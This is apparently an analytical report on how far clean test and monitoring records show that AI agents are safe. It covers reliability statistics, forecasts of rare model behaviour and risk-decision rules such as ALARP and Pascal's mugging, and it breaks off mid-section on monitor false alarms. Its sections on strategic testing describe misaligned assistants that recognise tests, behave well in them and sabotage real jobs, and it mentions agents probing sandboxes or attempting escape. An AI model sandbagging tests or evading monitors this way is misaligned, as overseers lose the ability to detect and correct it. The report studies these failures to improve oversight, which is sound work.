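Aircraft engineers faced the limits of testing long before AI developers did. A commonly quoted requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a complex program was that reliable.

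Suppose you start with no opinion about a program's reliability, and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. On Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run cleanly for a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

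Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing one would require even more testing.

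AI developers can accumulate operating hours more easily than aircraft makers because they can run far more copies of a system. Ten million agents working in parallel would accumulate Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about six weeks. It is harder to show that those hours resemble future use and that the monitors would have noticed a failure.

Repairing each failure as it appears doesn't remove the need for long testing. Common faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the program as much as before. Retraining a model to remove a bad habit raises the same problem,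 because nobody can be sure that nothing else changed.

A developer might instead rely on its past successes. If a way of building software has worked *n* times out of *n*, and you had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability you assign to it working next time should be (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this leaves a 1/12 chance of failure. No AI company has released enough models for this argument to support a very low probability of failure. The argument also requires the new product to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

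They argued that engineers could build extremely reliable software but would not know how reliable it was until it had been in use for a very long time. British guidelines for nuclear power took this into account. However good safety-critical software looked, operators could not assume that it would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### How much silence is worth

People usually have some opinion about a model before they see its record, and Bayes' theorem shows how a clean record should change that opinion. Suppose 2% of 10,000 models have a hidden tendency to misbehave, and monitoring would reveal it 90% of the time. Monitoring then exposes 180 of the 200 bad models. The other 20 are among the 9,820 models with clean records, so the chance that any one of these is bad has fallen from 2% to about 0.2%.

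If monitoring would have revealed the tendency only 30% of the time, 140 of the remaining 9,940 models are bad, or about 1.4%. In both cases, the record shows no detected evasion.

| Chance that monitoring would have revealed the tendency | Chance of the tendency after a clean record, starting from 2% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 30% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.02% |
| 99.995% | 1 in a million |

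Anthropic relies partly on not having seen certain kinds of misbehaviour, and how much that shows depends heavily on which row of the table Anthropic is in. When it claims that its models are bad at hiding, it is in effect claiming to be near the bottom of the table.

The last row is very demanding. By the rule of three, a developer would have to plant about 60,000 realistic cases, and have the monitors catch them all, to show that the monitors miss fewer than one case in 20,000.

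Waiting longer helps only if each month brings a new chance of discovery. Suppose monitoring has an independent 30% chance of exposing a bad model each month. After a year without a detection, the 2% probability that the model is bad falls to about 0.03%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the monitors can see this kind of misbehaviour at all, and that if they can, they catch it in the first month. The probability then falls to 1.4% after one month and stays there for the other eleven. Random failures are more like the first case, and adaptive failures are more like the second, because the behaviour that survives is the behaviour the monitors miss.

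The starting probability matters too, so two people who agree completely about what the monitors would have caught can still disagree about how worried to be. Someone who begins at 50%, as a reader persuaded by MIRI might, ends at about 9% even if monitoring would have revealed the tendency 90% of the time.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A developer may have more than a clean record, such as a detailed argument that the risk is one in a million. But that figure is the risk if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explain in *Probing the Improbable* how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

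P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw. If the developer worked hard on the same argument and got its estimate down to one in a billion, without making a flaw any less likely, the total would fall only from eleven in a million to ten.

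Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many papers with serious errors are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts that suggest dose errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though people have strong reasons to be careful there.

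Their main example comes from particle physics. Before a collider called RHIC opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the physicists had calculated.

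The argument that the RHIC particle collider was safe relied partly on the fact that similar collisions in nature had not destroyed the Earth. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. Any observers would find that their planet had survived, even in a universe where such collisions were dangerous. A clean monitoring record has the same weakness if the monitors would have raised no alert whether or not a model was misbehaving.

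Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but nobody should treat the original figure as if the flaw had been impossible. This caution applies even more to the figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that a physicist gave in a talk about black holes at a later collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

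When a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flaw in the argument for it is more likely to mean that the risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. With an estimate of 40%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

The more serious difficulty is estimating P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the example above, if it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would make no difference. The formula therefore doesn't show that small estimates are always too low, but it does mean that a developer who wants others to accept a very small one also has to explain why things would probably go well if the argument failed.

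A second argument can help a great deal if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose each independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, and either alone, if sound, would show that the risk is one in a million. The chance that both are flawed is then 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from eleven in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But if both arguments wrongly assume that the model is bad at hiding, both fail, just as a gap in shared logs can cause several monitors to fail.

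### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Counting only failures loses information, because it treats a test that a model almost failed the same as one it passed easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to use the near misses.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. For each request in a test set, Jones and colleagues measure the probability *p* that it produces the bad behaviour, which they call its "elicitation probability". They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set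 is to produce the behaviour.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 10 requests has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a failure, the riskiest of 100 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻² chance. The exponent halves each time the set grows tenfold. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no failure. But if the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests would produce a failure one time in ten, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in three.

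Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method also did fairly well at forecasting when a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, although the model may behave differently as an agent.

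The forecasts covered sets of requests at most a thousand times larger than the test set. They also assumed that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and that the people making them don't adapt to the model.

Later work shows how much the assumption about the source matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, the method underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word. The paper also explains how forecasts can go badly wrong if, for example, one prompt in a hundred million is of a special kind that usually makes a model misbehave. A test set of a million will probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The line describes only the ordinary prompts, so it can't predict the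 failures that the special ones cause.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. But they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. Training against a monitor has the same problem.

Very small elicitation probabilities can now be estimated with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that one small Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of a set of harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. They avoid most of those attempts by sampling from a version of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, then correcting for the difference. This let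 them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Using real conversations can also make tests more informative. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. These tests are more representative than invented ones and should be harder for the model to recognise as tests. A post about the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that when the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*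 that the method has trouble with very rare behaviour. Their own method can estimate rarer events, but it uses artificial prompts, and they say the results don't estimate how often something will happen in real use.

These methods are all most useful for failures that depend on chance or on an unlucky request. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its elicitation probabilities will be low on every test request, and the forecast will be low too.

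### Tests that the system may recognise

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what a clean test record means in that case. Its example is an AI coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. The developer runs 1,000 tests and, if they reveal no deliberate security flaws, uses the assistant for 10,000 real jobs.

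A simple safety argument could be based on the assumption that a misaligned assistant sabotages 1% of jobs at random. Such an assistant would be very unlikely to pass 1,000 tests, so a clean record would reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than one in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant can always recognise a test, and behaves well in tests but not in real jobs. It will pass every test, so the chance of misalignment is still 50% however many tests are run.

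Perfectly realistic tests would help, but passing them all would still be limited evidence that the assistant is aligned. If the assistant can't tell tests from real jobs, it has to sabotage both at the same rate. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate for a misaligned assistant is about one job in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it sabotages about ten of the 10,000 real jobs. By Bayes' theorem, the clean record reduces the chance of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%. With ten times as many tests, the assistant's best strategy would be to sabotage a tenth as often, so its chance of passing them all would barely change, but it would sabotage only about one real job instead of ten.

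The analysis is more complicated if the assistant can sometimes tell whether a job is a test or real. Suppose real jobs often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. An assistant that sees no such sign can infer that it is probably in a test, and behave well until a sign appears. It will pass every test, however many there are. If instead real jobs rarely contain such a sign and most tests are easy to recognise, an assistant that sees no sign of either may conclude that the job is probably real. It then misbehaves, and a few realistic tests can catch it.

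So besides removing whatever makes a test look artificial, developers need to find out what real jobs contain that tests never do, and either add it to the tests or keep it out of the jobs. Public tests are a particular problem, because a model may have read about them during training. Kovařík and colleagues suggest research on keeping some tests private, and on whether improvements in AI make realistic tests easier to build or easier to recognise.

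These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to real systems. The assistant in the models calculates its best strategy perfectly, which no current AI system is known to do. But the problem can arise without any strategy, as it did with Ofria's self-copying programs.

Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence far from conclusive for some people's view that testing will stop working altogether for superintelligent systems and that better tests will only create a false sense of safety. Judging from their models, whether testing keeps working seems to depend less on a system's general intelligence than on how well it can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers can measure.

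### Evidence that would justify a lower estimate

The most useful measurement would be how often a developer's monitors catch harmful actions that outsiders have planted in ordinary work. If the monitors catch all of 300 such actions, the rule of three puts their miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This result applies only to actions like the planted ones, so the outsiders would have to include kinds that the monitors' designers had not thought of, as well as actions by capable models with a reason to avoid detection.

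A clean test record would also deserve much more weight than it does now if removing a model's suspicion that it was being tested hardly changed its behaviour across many realistic situations.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking what an argument implies about smaller and more common accidents. A developer who thinks serious sabotage is extremely unlikely should also be able to predict how often its agents will ignore a minor restriction or misreport their work. If the developer predicts ten cases in a million sessions and outsiders find ten, the argument has passed a test. If they find 500, the developer's estimate for serious sabotage is doubtful too, even though no serious sabotage has happened.

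Suppose a developer had all this evidence, and it showed that monitoring would reveal a hidden tendency to misbehave 99% of the time. Starting from 2%, a clean record would reduce the chance of such a tendency to 0.02%. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the planted actions were nothing like the real danger, and that the monitors would have missed it completely. The total is then

0.99 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.04%,

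or about 4 in 10,000, half of it from the chance that the tests were the wrong ones. This is the chance that the tendency exists, and the chance that it leads to a catastrophe would be lower. To defend a figure like one in a million, the developer would also need good reasons to think that a misbehaving system could do little damage.

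## How much weight an unlikely catastrophe deserves

Even a developer with unusually good evidence could face a chance of a few in 10,000 that its agents have a hidden tendency to misbehave. More testing can't reduce that chance to zero, so the developer has to decide how much to spend guarding against a danger that probably doesn't exist, and people who agree on the probability can still disagree about how much that should be.

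### Expected loss

The simplest approach is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected loss. A safeguard is worth adopting if it prevents more expected loss than it costs:

(probability without it − probability with it) × harm > cost.

Maximising expected utility, a more general version of this idea, is the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

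Suppose a developer could make its agents wait for a second monitor, from an outside company, to approve every high-impact action. This would cost £30 million a year, mostly in delays. Suppose also that without this safeguard there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an agent gets past the existing monitors and kills 10,000 people, perhaps by shutting down hospitals and power stations. The safeguard would halve that chance, saving five lives a year on average. At £2 million per life, it would prevent an expected loss of £10 million a year. It would cost three times that, so under this rule the developer should not adopt it.

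These numbers are invented, except for the value of a life. That is double the £1 million in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to allow for inflation since 2001. The calculation counts everyone's losses. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would value the safeguard at £1 million, which is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

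The answer can depend on an outcome far worse and far less likely than the one in the example. Suppose a small fraction of these disasters killed everyone. At £2 million each, eight billion deaths come to £16 quadrillion. The safeguard would then be worth its price if more than 1 in 400,000 of these disasters killed everyone. Nobody knows whether the right fraction is 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or zero, so the formula can't determine whether the safeguard is worth its price in this case.

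### How small risks add up

A yearly chance of 0.1% sounds small, but several developers may each run that risk for many years. With ten developers over twenty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%,

if the chances are independent. A manager at one company, looking at the coming year, sees a risk of 1 in 1,000 and may reasonably think there are more urgent problems. A government looking at the whole industry over two decades sees a risk of almost one in five.

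If the ten developers share a weakness and always fail in the same years, the total chance of any failure is only about 2%. The expected number of failures is still 0.2, because failures are rarer but happen ten at a time. Ten failures at once would usually be worse than one, but if a single failure is enough to end civilisation, the shared weakness is the safer case.

The 0.1% might instead express doubt about a single fact, such as whether models of this type can hide their aims at all. If they can't, running them for longer adds no risk, and the total stays at 0.1%. Real risks probably combine chance events with doubts of this kind, and they change as models become more capable and monitors improve. Multiplying a yearly figure by the number of years therefore gives only a rough estimate, though a better one than ignoring the number of years.

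### Pascal's mugging

Maximising expected value leads to strange choices when the stakes can grow without limit. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger without a gun who tells Pascal that he has magic powers and will reward him tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

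Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can make a bigger promise. One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal uses it himself early in the conversation, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but thinks 20,000 livres much less likely. This reply works well for money but less well for magic, because someone who could grant any wish might find a large one no harder than a small one. Another reply is that some other stranger might reward Pascal just as generously for keeping his wallet. The two possibilities cancel out if they are equally likely, but Pascal would need a reason to think they are exactly equal.

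*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who wants a free pint in a pub. The mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than on magic.

Some philosophers think the mugger's reasoning is broadly right. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better. Its first argument starts with one life saved for certain. Most people would exchange that for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives. They might then accept another slight cut in probability to save vastly more lives, and so on. After about 14 million such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every exchange was an improvement, the final gamble is better than saving the one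 life for certain.

You can avoid this conclusion by refusing one of the exchanges. Wilkinson accepts that this might seem a small sacrifice, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems. Suppose you would give up one certain life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough others, but would never give up a million certain lives at those odds, however many others you might save. Your preference then changes when all the stakes grow in proportion, even though the odds stay the same. A cap on how much any outcome can count has this effect. It can also make your choice about a gamble today depend on how many people have already lived, including in ancient Egypt.

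The main objection to fanaticism is that its verdicts are very hard to believe. For example, it can require letting a billion people die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a sufficiently wonderful future. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor, and cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That is a good reason to distrust people who ignore 1% risks, but a much weaker reason to trust a formula at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where nobody has any experience to check it against.

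### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Under this rule, Pascal would keep his wallet in the "Pascal's mugging" thought experiment, where a mugger promises him an enormous but very improbable reward for handing it over. Part of Monton's argument is that people live only once, so they don't make enough decisions for extremely rare gains to average out.

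That is more persuasive for one person's private gambles than for decisions that affect everyone. Wilkinson points out that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices. If every developer ignored its own small risk, the total risk could still be large.

Cut-offs also give odd results when many unlikely outcomes add up to something likely. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large maximum. With a maximum of $998, there are 1,000 equally likely results, and the average payment is $498.50. Someone who ignores every possibility below 1 in 500 would ignore all 1,000 results and see no reason to play. Pruss thinks a more careful version of the rule can avoid this problem.

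Using a cut-off also gives different results depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. A developer that ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000 has to count a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, but it could ignore the same risk one day at a time, because each day's share is only about 1 in 365,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who use a cut-off become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one, when the chances are below the cut-off.

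A sensible cut-off would have to apply to the total risk from a whole policy. It would also have to be very low, or it would exclude dangers that people already spend money guarding against, such as plane crashes.

### Whether monitor evasion is that unlikely

Pascal gave the mugger a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion. The published figures about AI are all far larger, but they measure very different things.

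| Published assessment | What it measures | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90%, from MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction, if governments don't intervene soon | How much of this depends on monitors failing |
| "Low", from Anthropic in August 2026 | The risk that its July models contribute to a catastrophe | A number |
| "Plausible", from METR for early 2026 | Whether agents inside four companies could start small rogue deployments | How likely a catastrophe is |
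| 9 of 43 runs, from UK AISI | Actions by one model that affected real people or organisations in a hacking exercise | How often this happens in ordinary work |
| 7 runs in 481 million transcripts, from Anthropic | Break-ins that Anthropic found | Break-ins that it missed |

None of these is the probability that an agent evades its monitors and causes a catastrophe. One way to estimate that probability is to break it into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a widely used model has a serious tendency to misbehave, a 5% chance that its monitors miss this until it acts, and a 1% chance that nobody can then contain the damage. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000. If each step is ten times less likely, the result is 1 in 20 million, still 500 million times Pascal's figure.

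The numbers are invented, but only extraordinary evidence could bring the resulting probability down to the level in Pascal's mugging. The 2026 break-ins make it hard to argue that the first step is nearly impossible, and doubt about the estimate itself also keeps the probability from falling very far. Monitor evasion therefore looks like the kind of risk that insurers and nuclear regulators deal with. People can argue for giving it a low priority, but calling it Pascal's mugging is not enough to dismiss it. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* complains that people now use that phrase for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes.

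The phrase does fit someone who accepts that the risk is one in a trillion and still thinks trillions of future lives justify any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, in which case safeguards against it would be wasted. But whether they are right depends on how AI systems behave, and the theory of rational choice can't resolve that question.

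### Precautionary principles

Governments often have to act before anyone can estimate how likely a danger is. Many treaties and laws therefore include some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious danger without waiting for proof.

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people who create a potential risk to show that it is acceptable, and requires governments to regulate even without evidence that significant harm is likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For instance, an outside monitor would need access to the AI agents' work, which gives hackers another way in. Taken literally, the strong principle forbids both installing the monitor and going without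 it.

Sunstein accepts milder versions. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein compares precaution to insurance and says it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is.
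- Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.
- Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a situation that economists call uncertainty, as opposed to risk.

The first two are reasons to apply the expected-loss rule properly. Only the third goes beyond that rule, and it matters here because developers can't reliably estimate how often a capable system would get past its monitors.

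HSE also becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. It gives some weight to thorough searches that repeatedly find no evidence of risk, but it does not treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses a more demanding test than expected loss. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a coal mine owner's duties, the Court of Appeal held that an owner could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

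Under ALARP, the company has to adopt a safeguard unless the cost is far greater than the benefit, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires the benefit to exceed the cost. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases: spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

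Neither the courts nor HSE has set an exact ratio of costs to benefits. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions rules of thumb from the nuclear industry, under which costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation does not consider whether a company can afford a measure, according to its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

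Alongside this test, HSE uses some approximate yearly limits:

- A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker is unacceptable for almost any group.
- For members of the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000.
- A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either.
- For a major industrial site, a risk above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable.

The last limit came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, so applying it to an AI company is only an analogy. If the 10,000 deaths in the example fell at random among Britain's roughly 70 million people, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 7 million, well inside the broadly acceptable range. Yet the risk to the country as a whole would be intolerable, because the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, five times the limit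 for accidents that kill 50 or more.

The developer's outside monitor costs three times what it saves. The developer can refuse to buy it if the risk counts as low and the permitted ratio of cost to savings is two, but not if the risk counts as high and the ratio is ten. HSE expects companies to consider how severe a major accident would be as well as the risk to each person, which favours the higher ratio.

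| Approach | Should the developer adopt the outside monitor? |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, with 10,000 deaths as the worst case | No, because it costs three times what it saves |
| Expected loss, including extinction | Yes, if extinction would follow more than 1 in 400,000 such disasters |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | No, because the chance of extinction no longer counts |
| Strong precautionary principle | No answer, because both choices carry some risk |
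| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | Probably, because the loss is catastrophic and its probability uncertain |
| ALARP | Yes, if the risk counts as high |

If the 50-death limit applied, the monitor would not be enough, because a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster is still too high. The developer would have to find further safeguards or stop using the agents in this way.

The rules give different results here because the safeguard costs only moderately more than its benefit is worth. If it cost £1 million a year, it would pass both the expected-loss rule and ALARP. At £1 billion a year, it would fail both, unless the calculation included extinction.

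### The price of caution

Britain's experience suggests that strict safety rules can go too far. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, found that the requirement to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) sometimes pushes them ever lower for negligible benefit.

Its clearest example is a target for radiation exposure. Regulators started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million and assumed that the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. Dividing the risk by that figure gives a yearly target of 0.02 thousandths of a sievert for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 thousandths a year from all sources, mostly natural background radiation and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. Each step seems reasonable,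 but the yearly target is a quarter of the dose from one flight.

Delays to nuclear power mean burning more gas. The Review estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in south-west England, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions. The government accepted the criticism in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Review had proposed going further and replacing the phrase with a test of what is proportionate.

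Safeguards on AI can also delay benefits. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If the outside monitor delayed it by a week, about 19 people would die as a result, and the monitor would take almost four years to save that many. The comparison with nuclear power has limits, though. Nuclear regulators have decades of records on reactors and know the size of the radiation doses in dispute. AI developers have far less evidence about how often agents get past monitors, so it is harder to tell when further caution has become pointless.

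The money could also go to more likely harms. If spending the same £30 million on ordinary security would save 20 lives a year, the outside monitor is a poor choice even if ALARP would require it when considered alone. HSE mentions a similar problem with railways, where it can't ask whether an operator's safety money would do more good in the health service because that is a question for the government. An AI company can compare uses of its own safety budget, but it can't easily compare them with what a hospital would do with the money.

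Precautions can cause harm directly too. HSE gives the example of a solvent ban that leads companies to switch to a more dangerous solvent. ONR asks companies to consider what happens if a safety measure activates when it shouldn't. A monitor that wrongly stops an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's computers could do more damage than the agent would have done. The calculation should include all these effects, which will sometimes outweigh the benefit of a safeguard, but it should still include the unlikely catastrophe.

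### When mistakes can't be undone

Besides adopting a safeguard or doing without it, a developer can often wait and learn more, which is especially valuable if a mistake would be irreversible.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to give its agents much wider access. This would bring benefits worth £100 million in the first year and £400 million after that. There is a 2% chance that the monitors have a serious flaw, which would eventually lead to an irreversible loss of £20 billion. Going ahead now is worth

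£500 million − 2% × £20 billion = £100 million.

That is better than never going ahead. But suppose the developer could spend a year testing the monitors first, at the cost of the first year's benefits. If the tests are certain to reveal any flaw, there is a 98% chance that the developer can safely go ahead and receive £400 million, and a 2% chance that it finds the flaw and stops. Waiting is then worth £392 million, almost four times as much as going ahead now.

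| Chance that a year of testing would reveal the flaw | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 0% | £0 |
| 25% | £98 million |
| 50% | £196 million |
| 100% | £392 million |

Waiting is the better choice if the tests have slightly more than a one in four chance of finding the flaw. If they have no chance of finding it, the developer gives up a year of benefits and then takes the same risk. This is a serious problem for adaptive failures, because a year of testing may not expose a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Pausing without better tests could therefore be worse than not pausing.

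Waiting is so valuable here because the damage can't be undone. If the developer could fix the flaw when it appeared and repair the damage for £1 billion, going ahead now would be worth £480 million, more than waiting for even a perfect test. So the view that this is an ordinary engineering problem is strongest for failures that people can notice and undo, while MIRI's argument is strongest for failures that are hidden or permanent.

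Waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. People whom a new treatment would have saved may die before it arrives, and a less careful competitor may go ahead in the meantime. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, paying something now so that they can still act once they know more.

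For an AI developer, one such option is the ability to withdraw an agent's access without serious disruption. This might mean keeping older software working and staff trained to do the agent's job, which costs money even if nobody ever needs them. The option also lets the developer keep learning while getting some of the agent's benefits. It is easiest to keep early on, because once hospitals and power companies depend on the agents, switching them off could itself cause a disaster.

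## Which design choices follow, and what they cost

One of several safeguards is to keep older software and trained staff ready so that people can switch an agent off. No developer has the resources to maintain all of these safeguards at full strength. Some are worth having only if AI systems are likely to evade or influence their monitors, while others would be worth having anyway because they catch ordinary mistakes.

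### Approval before an action, or review after it

Anthropic used to review only a sample of transcripts after most of its model tests. It has now built a monitor that acts during the test. If an agent aggressively probes its test environment or tries to escape, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Approving an agent's actions takes time. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour, a two-second automatic check on each one adds less than seven minutes, while a three-minute check by a person adds ten hours. Developers can therefore use automatic approval for almost everything, but human approval is practical only for rare actions with large effects, such as moving money or deleting backups.

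Reviewing whole sessions afterwards avoids these delays, but comes too late to prevent the harm.

Approval can also make adaptive failure more likely unless a block ends the attempt and developers keep the block from influencing the model's training. An agent that is blocked gets immediate feedback and may try another route. If this happens during training, the model may learn to avoid whatever the monitor catches. Anthropic uses a similar monitor in some of its training, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

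### Ten harmful actions in a million

Whether a monitor acts before or after the event, most of its alarms will be false if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The number of alarms each day is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,010.

About ten of these are real, so an alarm has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

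If each alarm takes three minutes to check, the company needs about 83 people checking alarms for six hours a day each. Each person will see a real case about once every eight working days, after dismissing roughly a thousand false alarms. They are unlikely to still be reading carefully by then.

Suppose the company has only ten reviewers, who together can check 1,200 alarms a day. It can make the monitor less sensitive, but this leads to more misses. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below are invented.

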